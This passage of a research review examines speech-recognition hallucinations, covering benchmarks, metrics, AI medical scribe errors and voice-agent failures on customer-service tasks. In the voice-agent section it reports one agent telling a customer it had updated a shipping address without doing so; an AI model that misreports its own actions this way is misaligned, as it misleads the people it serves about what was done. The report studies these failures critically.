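The weaker claim has partial exceptions. Wang and colleagues sorted 593 errors by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B according to cause. They attributed 16% of the errors on listening tasks to misheard speech and 15% to misrecognised sounds. In the largest group, at 46%, the model had lost track of the earlier audio, which they say essentially leads to hallucinated responses. The listening tasks include music and other sounds, so misheard speech presumably causes a larger share of the errors on questions about speech. Sakshi and colleagues did similar work for MMAU, but their category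 of perception errors does not separate misheard words from invented sounds.

Both teams sorted the errors of one or two models by hand after scoring. This did not change the scores, in which a misheard word and an invented one still count the same.

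## How speech recognition fails and how its inventions are counted

WER also does not distinguish misheard words from invented ones. To separate the two, researchers have studied why recognisers invent text and devised several other measures.

### Why recognisers write words that nobody spoke

Many modern recognisers write a transcript much as a chatbot writes a reply. An encoder processes the sound, and a second network, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time. If *A* is the sound and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens, the probability of a transcript is

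$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid A) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, A)$$

The decoder predicts each token from both the sound and the text so far. This helps when a speaker mumbles, because the decoder has learned which words usually follow which. But it still predicts a next token when the sound contains almost no information. It then relies mainly on the text and continues with a common phrase.

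A simplified calculation shows how noise shifts the balance. Suppose someone says a rare phrase that sounds almost the same as a common one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{rare} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{common} \mid \text{sound})} = \frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{rare})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{common})} \times \frac{P(\text{rare})}{P(\text{common})}$$

A common phrase might be 20 times as frequent in ordinary language as a rare one. If a clear recording fits the rare phrase 100 times as well, the rare phrase is 5 times as likely (100 / 20). If noise reduces that advantage from 100 to 4, the common phrase is 5 times as likely (20 / 4). A neural decoder does not calculate frequency and fit separately, but its training leads to a similar trade-off.

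*MondegreensEval* tests this with 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly identical but differ in meaning. A mondegreen is a misheard phrase that still makes some sense, such as "José, can you see" for "O say can you see". The benchmark uses synthesised speech and compares five versions of Whisper with wav2vec2, an older type of recogniser. The recognisers substituted one phrase for the other more often as noise increased. The rate peaked at 20.5% for Whisper-medium, when the noise was about three times as powerful as the speech. Larger models were not consistently better.

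The benchmark also measures how much probability Whisper assigns to each phrase, which can reveal a preference even when the transcript is correct. On 72–80% of the pairs, these probabilities were biased toward the phrase that the language prior favours. Phrases that sounded more alike caused more confusion, but similarity explains only about 13% of the variation (correlation −0.36).

*MondegreensEval* concludes that the bias lies in the decoder's attention weights, because it persisted when Whisper ran without its previous output as context. This experiment is weak evidence, because that context is text from an earlier stretch of audio and removing it should hardly matter for a single short phrase.

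A recogniser can also produce fluent nonsense when it is given the wrong language label. *OWLS* (2025) tested models of different sizes on Afrikaans speech labelled as English. The smallest model transcribed a sentence about the cropped edges of a television picture as "Dore the rear of the ozvatioctiva fissic". A model 36 times as large began its transcript with "The door of the red house was fatty". The larger model's English was much better, but its transcript was no closer to what the speaker said.

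If a recogniser's learned language patterns override the audio, giving the audio more influence should reduce such failures. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, tried this on four recognisers built on language models. They collected cases in which a recogniser translated speech instead of transcribing it, followed a spoken instruction such as "please translate", repeated itself or dropped most of the words. Their method keeps only the tokens that are at least 54.9% as likely as the decoder's first choice, then picks the one that best fits the audio.

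According to a judge model, the method removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of the failures. But of the 3,997 transcripts that it appeared to repair, only 28.8% had at most a tenth of their words wrong, while 52.0% contained ordinary recognition errors. The recogniser often stopped inventing text but still failed to recover what the speaker had said.

Kuang and colleagues also had the recogniser Qwen3-ASR choose tokens by their fit to the audio alone. Its WER on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points. Their measure of fit is crude, so this result does not show how much information the sound contained. It suggests that developers cannot simply remove the influence of the learned language patterns that lead to invented text, because the recogniser also needs them to transcribe ordinary speech.

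### Having a judge model compare two transcripts

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, introduced the hallucination error rate:

$$\text{HER} = \frac{\text{transcripts classed as hallucinated}}{\text{all transcripts}} \times 100\%$$

GPT-4o mini receives the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, but not the recording, and assigns each pair to one of three classes. The table shows examples from its instructions.

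| What changed | Class |
|---|---|
| "A millimeter" became "Miller made her" | Error, but not a hallucination |
| "Indeed, ah!" became a string of "ay ay ay" | Error, but not a hallucination |
| Paracetamol and rest became amoxicillin and surgery | Hallucination |
| "Store" became "shop" | No error |

The instructions also count "meaningful contradictions" as hallucinations. A recogniser that transcribes "can" as "can't" could therefore raise the HER without writing any text unrelated to the sound. Repetitive nonsense does not count, even if it goes on for hundreds of words.

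To check GPT-4o mini as a judge, Atwany and colleagues had people classify 500 transcripts with a WER above 60%. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of them, while two human annotators agreed on 71%. GPT-4o mini agreed more often with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), than with people, so agreement between two judge models is not good evidence that either is right. An earlier method that used fixed thresholds for measures such as WER agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 10%.

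Atwany and colleagues then tested 20 recognisers on speech from several fields. The table shows four of them, with WER before the slash and HER after it.

| Recogniser | Audiobooks | Home recordings | Interviews | Mock medical consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 2.2% / 0.3% | 32.4% / 15.8% | 15.5% / 7.9% | 19.2% / 4.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.0% / 0.7% | 36.3% / 15.6% | 47.4% / 32.1% | 25.5% / 22.8% |
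| HuBERT | 2.2% / 0.1% | 58.5% / 14.3% | 21.3% / 2.4% | 32.2% / 12.0% |
| wav2vec2 | 6.5% / 0.0% | 64.0% / 18.6% | 43.4% / 6.2% | 47.9% / 13.7% |

All four recognisers rarely hallucinated on audiobooks but did much worse elsewhere. HuBERT and wav2vec2 have an encoder but no separate decoder that continues text. On the interviews, HuBERT got more words wrong than Whisper but had less than a third of Whisper's HER, as the language-habits explanation would predict. On the medical consultations, HuBERT had the higher HER, which fits that explanation less well. When Atwany and colleagues added noise designed to fool recognisers, the judge classed every HuBERT transcript as a hallucination. A recogniser can evidently get a high HER without a language-model decoder, perhaps because the judge treats badly garbled text as fabricated.

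### Four scores instead of one

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHALLOW, a benchmark that calculates four scores for a transcript and does not combine them. Lower scores are better.

- **Lexical:** inserted, substituted and deleted words, with the most weight on insertions.
- **Phonetic:** how different the transcript would sound from the reference if read aloud.
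- **Morphological:** changes in sentence structure, and errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation.
- **Semantic:** changes in meaning, both in short groups of words and in the whole sentence.

The lexical score normally uses the formula

$$\text{lexical score} = 0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

where *r*ᵢ, *r*ₛ and *r*_d are the proportions of inserted, substituted and deleted words. If a patient says "I can not rotate my neck" and the recogniser leaves out "not", one of six words is missing. The score is 0.2 × 1/6, or 3.3 on a scale of 100. The semantic score for the same error is 60.8, which better reflects its seriousness.

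Koudounas and colleagues took that example from a test of the audio-language model Phi-4-Multimodal on medical speech. The table shows how the scores separate errors that count the same under WER.

| Spoken | Transcribed | WER | Phonetic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can not rotate my neck | I can rotate my neck | 17% | 29.4 | 60.8 |
| is my cut infected or just healing | is my cat infected or just healing | 14% | 0.0 | 56.3 |
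| I feel like the room is spinning | I feel like the room is empty | 14% | 18.1 | 56.8 |
| I feel lightheaded | I feel light headed | 67% | 26.8 | 8.5 |

The phonetic score has a misleading name. Koudounas and colleagues say it measures "phonetic fabrications", meaning wrong words that sound like the right ones, but the formula gives a higher score the less alike the two texts sound. "Cat" for "cut" scores zero. A low phonetic score with a high semantic score suggests a misheard word, so the two scores are more informative together than either is alone.

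In tests of 12 models on ten collections of English speech, Phi-4-Multimodal had the lowest average word error rate (WER), at 12.1%, but Qwen2.5-Omni had the best semantic score. SALMONN had a WER of 99.9% but a better semantic score than HuBERT, whose WER was 40.9%. A few very long transcripts may have inflated SALMONN's WER.

The extra scores matter most for difficult speech. When WER was low, all four had correlations above 0.8. At a WER of 50%, some of the correlations were weak or negative, so a transcript could have good grammar and the wrong meaning. But Koudounas and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and a hospital might reasonably penalise a deleted "not" more heavily than an inserted word.

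### Having people listen

HER and SHALLOW both compare texts, so neither can establish what was audible. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), ten paid annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked every word or phrase in the output of seven recognisers that had "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Two people annotated each clip independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high (Cohen's kappa 0.87).

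| Recogniser | Transcripts with a hallucination | WER | Hallucinations among its ten commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Whisper large v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
| Whisper large v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |

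Barański and colleagues chose the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates do not show how often recognisers invent text in ordinary use. Comparing the columns is more useful. Canary-1B-Flash had by far the highest WER but fewer hallucinated transcripts than three of the others. It also got stuck in loops most often, which may have inflated its WER. Some hallucinated transcripts had a WER as low as 6.25%.

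The invented text was often ordinary. All seven recognisers hallucinated "you", "thank you", "okay" and "good". Training data probably explains some of these hallucinations. Atwany and colleagues cite earlier research that linked Whisper's tendency to write "Thank you for watching" to YouTube material. In HalluAudio, the audio-language model Phi-4-Multimodal responded to white noise with "and subscribe for more videos!", which looks like the same tendency.

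Some hallucinations, such as a stray "okay", do little harm, but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's hallucinations as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said.

Barański and colleagues also used the human labels to test automatic detectors on transcripts from Whisper large v3. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that people had also marked, recall is the share of marked transcripts that the detector found, and F1 combines the two:

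$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, comparing the output with a reference | 30.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, comparing the output with a reference | 50.0% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Classifier using one decoder layer | 57.8% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Classifier using seven text measures | 48.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
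| Classifier using three decoder layers | 53.9% | 58.5% | 56.1% |

The best detector used values from inside Whisper's decoder and needed no reference transcript, but almost half of its warnings were false, and it missed about four in ten hallucinations.

GPT-4o mini's result matters for HER, which uses the same model as its judge. The model flagged about 2.1 times as many transcripts as people did (recall divided by precision). Part of the excess may arise because the HER instructions include contradictions, while the annotators looked only for text without a counterpart in the sound. The clips were also unusually hard. Even so, a HER of 20% may correspond to a much lower rate of invented text.

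### WildASR's tests of noise, speakers and language

Tay and colleagues used WildASR to measure where recognition fails. They tested seven systems in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1. All the recordings came from human speakers, and the researchers added some of the distortions afterwards to measure each separately.

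The baseline was clean recordings of people reading sentences aloud, where the average error rate across systems and languages was 5.7%. The systems made more errors on conversation, even without distortion, as the first row of the next table shows. The figures are averages over the seven systems, measured in words for English and in characters for the other languages.

| Conversational speech | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
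|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 14.6% | 19.7% | 19.5% |
| Echoing room | 31.9% | 25.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| Distant microphone | 26.0% | 23.1% | 33.7% | 40.1% |
| Landline or internet call | 20.5% | 16.9% | 29.1% | 24.8% |
| Older mobile call | 22.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaps filled with noise | 87.6% | 24.9% | 138.7% | 140.5% |
| Overloaded microphone | 30.6% | 37.3% | 52.0% | 46.6% |

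The noise gaps had the largest effect, although they left all the words in place. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, lasting 0.6 to 2 seconds in total, between stretches of speech. English errors rose from 19.9% to 87.6% in conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% in read speech.

Only insertions can push an error rate above 100%. The Japanese rate of 138.7% therefore means that inserted characters amounted to at least 38.7% of the reference length. The English figure is harder to interpret, because a recogniser that stopped writing at the first gap would also get a high error rate without inventing anything.

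Some of the averages are high because of one system. With a distant microphone, the average error on read English was 15.8%, but Nova 2 had 71.0% and the other six systems averaged 6.6%. Qwen2-Audio's 48.3% similarly raised the average on landline speech. The noise gaps seem more general, since even Gemini 3 Pro, among the most accurate systems on clean speech, had an error rate of 61.2% on conversation, averaged across the languages.

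Speakers made a large difference too. Tay and colleagues tested this only in English and Chinese because they lacked good recordings in the other two languages.

| Speakers | Range of errors, English | Range of errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |
| People with accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |

Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate in all three Chinese groups, and no other system got below 34%. Tay and colleagues suggest that its training data covered Chinese more broadly. The English recordings of older adults (aged 50 or over) were easier than the clean baseline, so they are a weak test of how well recognisers work on ageing voices.

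Whisper had a much lower error rate on synthetic child speech than on real children's speech (3.7% against 21.7%). Easier words cannot explain the difference, because the synthesis program used the same English transcripts. The synthetic voice had a child's pitch but lacked real children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

Even the wording of the request can change the error rate. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same instruction to transcribe a recording. The standard deviation of the error rate across the ten versions was 46.1 percentage points on Chinese children's speech, but never exceeded 0.6 in English.

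### Where WER and HER disagree

The remaining WildASR tests concern what people say. They include very short utterances, recordings that break off early, and sentences that mix English with another language. Tay and colleagues measured both the ordinary error rate and HER on these tests. The table gives both, with HER after the slash.

| System | Short English | English cut off | Chinese mixed with English | Short Japanese |
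|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 43.2% / 36.3% | 13.5% / 7.8% | 33.7% / 68.4% | 56.8% / 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% / 35.4% | 15.3% / 10.5% | 20.7% / 7.0% | 48.6% / 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% / 27.3% | 10.6% / 6.7% | 7.2% / 3.7% | 55.4% / 31.2% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7% / 20.5% | 38.1% / 12.4% | 21.9% / 12.0% | 37.3% / 21.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7% / 23.3% | 13.0% / 6.1% | 12.3% / 8.9% | 59.2% / 40.6% |
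| Scribe V1 | 57.2% / 38.5% | 12.9% / 10.9% | 10.2% / 7.6% | 94.9% / 50.0% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 39.8% / 21.4% | 12.2% / 7.7% | 12.0% / 10.9% | 154.1% / 9.4% |

Short English utterances, such as "stop" or "how are you", had error rates of 38.7–73.9%. Tay and colleagues suggest this is because a one-second clip contains little sound to work with, a decoder with little context tends to write too much, and developers often remove very short clips from their training data. One system responded to a speaker's "Yeah" with an apology that it could not listen to audio files.

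Some systems finished the sentence when a recording broke off early. In one clip the speaker said only "so Putin took the", and the transcript added 16 words about Putin's view of the West. Because the reference has four words, those additions give a word error rate (WER) of 400%. The clips came from YODAS, a collection of YouTube audio, so the recogniser's training data could have included the full sentence. The added words are absent from the clip whether the recogniser memorised them or made them up.

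Nova 2's result on mixed Chinese and English shows how HER can exceed the error rate. The error rate counts individual words and characters, whereas HER counts whole transcripts. If a third of each transcript is wrong and the mistakes change the meaning of two transcripts in three, the error rate will be about 33% and the HER about 67%. Tay and colleagues say Nova 2's figures are evidence of "substantial semantic fabrication". That may be too strong, because recognisers often replace a foreign term with similar-sounding words in the main language. If the replacement contradicts what the speaker said, the judge could class a misheard word as a hallucination.

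Whisper shows the opposite pattern on short Japanese utterances, with an error rate of 154.1% and a HER of 9.4%. Repetition could explain the difference, since the instructions by Atwany and colleagues don't count it as hallucination. The clips have at most five characters each, so one looping transcript can add hundreds of errors to a small total of reference characters. Across all 467 clips, five loops of 500 characters each would add at least 107 percentage points to the error rate but affect only about 1% of the transcripts.

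The 9.4% also seems to come from a small sample. All seven HERs for short Japanese speech are multiples of 1/32, rounded to one decimal place, and some, such as Scribe's 50.0%, are impossible with 467 clips. The judge apparently classified 32 transcripts per system and counted three of Whisper's as hallucinations. The two measures clearly diverge, but three transcripts are too few to conclude that Whisper rarely invents Japanese text.

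### How far the WildASR results reach

Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on WildASR recordings, so most of the speech must have been intelligible. Tay and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how they did on each kind of recording, so it is unclear whether people found the one-second clips as easy as the rest. Tay and colleagues also do not name the judge model used for their HER scores.

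WildASR was made by researchers at Boson AI, which develops voice models and has an interest in showing that recognition remains unsolved. Their choice of difficult recordings could favour that conclusion, although they have published the data, so others can repeat the tests. They ran no task that used the transcripts, so WildASR can show that a system wrote the wrong words, but not that a voice agent then gave a wrong answer or deleted the wrong file.

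The seven systems all date from early 2026 or before, and several were already old. More recent evidence suggests that the failures continue but does not give a comparable rate. Kuang and colleagues collected 400 failures by the newer Qwen3-ASR in each of six groups of tests, which included mixed Chinese and English speech. Because they searched specifically for failures, this count does not measure how often Qwen3-ASR fails. WildASR also does not cover overlapping speakers or live audio, both of which are common in conversations with voice agents.

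### Errors in medical notes

Transcription hallucinations also occur outside benchmarks. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken. According to Koudounas and colleagues, 38% of these inventions included explicit harms, such as violent content or false claims of authority. Several successors and competitors to Whisper have since appeared, so the 1% figure is mainly of historical interest.

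Doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began studying them after patients reported errors in their records, according to Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026). In August 2026 it warned that scribes were getting diagnoses and drug names wrong. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several cases. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient learned of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor hadn't prescribed or discussed. The Next Web writes that no "hallucinated fact" misled anyone, but the Prozac instruction seems to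 be a hallucinated fact.

These cases do not give an error rate. *One note in three* (2026) reports 618 findings of error, some of them about the same mistake, in notes from three scribes already in use. Ontario's auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in tests with simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). A scribe transcribes and summarises a conversation, so readers cannot tell from the finished note whether the recogniser wrote "Prozac" or the language model added it later.

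## What transcription errors do to the answers

Researchers can separate the recogniser's errors from the language model's by asking the same system the same question twice and changing only how easy the speech is to transcribe. They can also replace the transcript with the correct text. In both cases, any change in the answers comes from the words the system received.

### The same questions in two voices

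In 2026, Nesterenko and colleagues used this method to test whether a hallucination rate changes when speech is easy to transcribe. They gave each of two systems a recording and a written question. One was Qwen2-Audio, an end-to-end model from 2024. The other was a cascade in which Whisper-medium transcribed the recording and the text model Qwen2.5-7B answered the question.

On the 100 questions about synthesised speech described earlier, Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 17.5% of the unanswerable ones when the prompt allowed it to decline, and it refused most of the answerable ones. With the same prompt, the cascade hallucinated on 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 4 of the 60 answerable ones. Because the cascade's transcript came from the same sound, the information needed to decline seemed to be audible, and Qwen2-Audio seemed to have reasoned badly about it.

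The result did not hold for human speech. Nesterenko and colleagues took 376 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions people wrote to look answerable. They used recordings of 40 people reading the passages aloud. With the same permission to decline, the cascade hallucinated on 67.7% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio on 69.8%.

This second test changed the questions as well as the voices. To separate the two effects, Nesterenko and colleagues found 26 passages that had both a synthetic and a human recording, and asked the same 214 questions about both sets of recordings. Of the 214 questions, 126 were unanswerable.

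| System and prompt | Hallucinated, synthetic voice | Hallucinated, human voice | Answered correctly, synthetic voice | Answered correctly, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, ordinary prompt | 64.3% | 87.3% | 94.3% | 71.6% |
| Cascade, allowed to decline | 11.1% | 65.9% | 86.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, ordinary prompt | 92.1% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio, allowed to decline | 78.6% | 72.2% | 87.5% | 79.5% |

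When allowed to decline, the cascade hallucinated on 14 of the 126 questions with the synthetic voice and on 83 with the human voices. Qwen2-Audio's rate fell slightly, which could easily be chance (p = 0.10). A test using only the synthetic recordings would have ranked the cascade far ahead, even though the two systems performed about equally on the human ones. This is a reason to be cautious about results such as VoiceBench's, where a cascade narrowly beat GPT-4o-Audio on speech that was about three-quarters synthetic.

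On synthetic speech, Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 17.5% of the unanswerable questions written by a language model and 78.6% of those written by people. The passages and recording lengths also differed, so the questions may not account for the whole gap, but a benchmark's hallucination rate can evidently depend heavily on how its questions are made.

### What the paired test leaves open

The cascade's language model received only text, so whatever changed its answers must have been in the transcripts. But Nesterenko and colleagues report no word error rate for either set of transcripts, and they did not run the cascade with the correct text. One run would have been enough for both voices, because the passages were the same. A hallucination rate near 11% would have pointed to errors in the human transcripts, while a rate near 66% would have suggested that something about the synthetic transcripts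 made the model unusually cautious.

The missing run matters because it is unclear why transcription errors would make a model answer questions it would otherwise decline. Whisper-medium turned "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik", which explains why the cascade got answerable questions wrong. Errors might also sometimes remove the mismatch that makes a question unanswerable. For example, if a passage describes a fort in Monterey and the question asks about a fort in Ontario, the model should decline, but it may answer if the transcript says "Ontario" instead of "Monterey". Nesterenko and colleagues give no example of this, and such coincidences are unlikely to explain most of the 69 extra hallucinations.

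The 126 questions concern only 26 passages, so a few badly transcribed recordings could account for many of the changed answers. All the synthetic speech came from one program, and the human speakers were reading aloud rather than conversing. The two systems also use different language models, so transcription alone may not explain the gap between them. Comparing the same system on synthetic and human speech avoids that problem.

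Qwen2-Audio hallucinated at about the same rate with the synthetic voice and the human recordings, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 8 to 9 percentage points lower with the human recordings. The steady hallucination rate therefore does not show that it recognized both voices equally well. It already hallucinated on most of the unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice, so there were few correct refusals that recognition errors could turn into hallucinations.

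Nesterenko and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model by training small statistical models, called probes, to predict from Qwen2-Audio's internal activations whether it was about to answer an unanswerable question. The best probe, which used the activations at the end of the prompt, ranked a question the model would answer above one it would not about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes that averaged the activations over the audio did little better than chance. They take this to mean that the risk lies in how the model combines the question with the recording, rather than in how it encodes the sound. However, an average over 30 seconds of speech could easily hide one misheard name. The 77% figure is also the highest of sixteen, and the model avoided hallucinating on only 25 of the 235 questions in this test.

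Their most doubtful claim is that the results rule out "a better front-end in front of a text model" as a remedy. They argue that human voices raised the cascade's hallucination rate from 11.1% to 65.9% because those voices are harder to transcribe. If so, a recogniser that transcribed them as well as Whisper-medium transcribed the synthetic voice should bring the rate back towards 11.1%. Whisper-medium is not the largest version of Whisper. The results do support the narrower claim that better transcription would not be enough on its own, since without permission to decline, the cascade hallucinated on 64.3% of the questions even with the synthetic voice.

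Nesterenko and colleagues also found and corrected a problem with their grading. Their software at first compared answers about stated facts with the key letter by letter, so it marked "thirty-two degrees Celsius" wrong when the key had "32 °C". Switching to a judge model raised accuracy scores by up to 30 points. The strict method had penalised the cascade most, because answers based on a transcript more often differ in wording from the key.

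### Giving the model the correct text

*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) includes the run that Nesterenko and colleagues left out. Jung and Choi took 1,500 Korean questions about written passages, converted the questions to synthetic speech and left the passages as text. They added noise to the speech at seven levels, transcribed it with Whisper-large-v3 and gave the transcripts to four text models. For comparison, each model also answered the original written questions.

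The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which here measure how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. "Equal noise" means the noise was as powerful as the speech, and "heavy noise" means it was ten times as powerful.

| Text model | Correct text | Clean speech | Equal noise | Heavy noise | Share of score kept in heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 51.8 | 63% |
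| SOLAR-10.7B | 66.3 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 58.0 | 68% |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 87.0 | 86.3 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 67% |
| *Character error rate* | *0%* | *3.2%* | *11.4%* | *49.8%* | |

The four models lost about one point on clean speech. In heavy noise, when Whisper's errors amounted to half the characters, all four kept roughly two thirds of their score. Jung and Choi infer that the damage depends mainly on the information lost in transcription, and that a stronger language model does little to reduce it. The similar proportional losses fit this explanation, although the best model lost 28 points and the weakest 19.

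These losses would probably be larger in a fully spoken task. A model with an intact passage can often guess what a garbled question was about, but this would be much harder if the recogniser had garbled the passage too.

Jung and Choi also tried warning the models that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, but the models still had to work out which words were wrong. F1 changed by less than one point for three of the models and fell by almost four points for SOLAR-10.7B.

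In Korean, that word may differ from the right one by a single character. Many Korean words come from one-syllable Chinese roots, and each syllable is written as one character. In one of Jung and Choi's examples, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about "the first dynasty". They collected 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.7 on them, compared with 81.9 on the full set of correct questions. Such transcripts have a low character error rate, so the rate clearly fails to predict the harm here. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because Jung and Choi do not report the model's score on the correct versions of these questions.

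The same two researchers and four others ran a similar control on spoken commands in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026). They trained models to turn a request into a structured record that a device can act on, such as "action: decrease, object: heat". They compared cascades, again with Whisper-large-v3, with versions of the end-to-end model Qwen2.5-Omni. On one set of smart-home commands, every system produced the right record 100% of the time from the correct text, so all their errors on recordings came from the switch to speech. With background chatter as loud as the command, the larger cascade got 60.2% right and the larger end-to-end model got 65.8%.

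Their examples show how a transcription error can lead a language model to a wrong action. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model issued an instruction to deactivate the feet. "Is it going to rain on Monday" was transcribed as "Is it going straight on Monday?", which the language model classified as a transport query. In each case the language model's output was reasonable given the transcript, though to a user the system would appear to be inventing requests.

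### Checking transcripts for false statements

Transcription errors can also impair software that looks for false statements. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had language models insert false or distorted details into news articles in English, Russian and Kazakh. Synthetic voices read both versions aloud, and speech recognisers transcribed them. Classifiers then had to pick out the altered articles without seeing the originals. A monitoring system for voice products might face a similar task, although the study does not test a model's own hallucinations.

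The word error rate was 7.3% in English, 9.1% in Russian and 34.0% in Kazakh. One classifier, RemBERT, lost 4.5 points of F1 on the English transcripts, 7.8 on the Russian and 9.4 on the Kazakh. Another, mDeBERTa, lost less than two points in every language, but its losses also grew with the error rate. A third lost most in English, where the error rate was lowest.

Some of these scores depend little on whether the text is true. When a language model reworded accurate Russian articles without changing any facts, RemBERT flagged all of them as altered, apparently because it had learned to recognise machine-written prose.

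A native speaker checked 120 of the Kazakh recordings against the source text and found major discrepancies in 38%. Some errors came from the synthetic voice, not the recogniser. For example, the voice pronounced the city of Oskemen as "Askemin", and the recogniser transcribed it that way. An answer key based on the script would therefore contain a different name from the one spoken in the recording.

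### Voice agents that have to complete a task

Voice agents act on what they hear, so an error can lead to a wrong order or a cancelled flight. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three end-to-end voice agents, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A simulated customer called, and the agent succeeded if it left the company's database in the right state. The voice agents completed 31–51% of the tasks on clear calls and 26–38% on realistic calls with noise, varied accents and interruptions, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text.

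Mishearing cannot explain that whole drop, because GPT-5 had time to reason before each reply, whereas a voice agent has to respond almost at once. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason first, completed only 54% of the tasks in writing, and the best voice agent came within three points of it on clear calls. On the shop tasks, accents lowered the agents' scores by 10 points on average, interruptions and other features of turn-taking by 7, and noise by 4. Google's agent lost only one point to accents, while xAI's lost 18.

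Ray and colleagues report that 79–90% of the failures they examined came from the agent rather than the simulated customer. The agent's share includes failures caused by words it misheard, so the breakdown by cause is more useful for judging the effect of transcription. The table also includes a later test from *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), in which the agents had to obtain a value such as an email address and save it exactly.

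| Main cause of the failed call | Tasks that failed even on clear calls | Tasks that failed only on realistic calls | Obtaining exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 | 42 |
| Agent reasoned badly | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent hallucinated | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent unresponsive, out of time or mistimed | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Agent at fault, raters disagreed on how | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Simulated caller at fault | 9 | 5 | 2 |
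| Other or unresolved | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 48 | 90 |

In the customer-service tasks, mishearing accounts for 26 of the agents' 77 failures, or about a third, and bad reasoning accounts for slightly more. One agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without having made any change, an error that better speech recognition could not have prevented. But each call is labelled only with its first critical error, and a misheard name at the start of a call could block every later step. Agents often failed to confirm a caller's identity because they got a name or email address wrong, even after the caller had spelled it out.

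Ray and Barres removed most of the reasoning from the task, and mishearing became the main cause of failure. A text agent completed all 200 of their tasks. Four configurations of newer voice models, including GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, succeeded in all three sound conditions on only 14–41% of them. Success was highest for dates, at 60%, and lowest for names of medicines, at 2%. Dates follow a familiar pattern, whereas the agents had no list of medicines to check names against. The AI scribes that wrote down the wrong drugs may have had the same difficulty.

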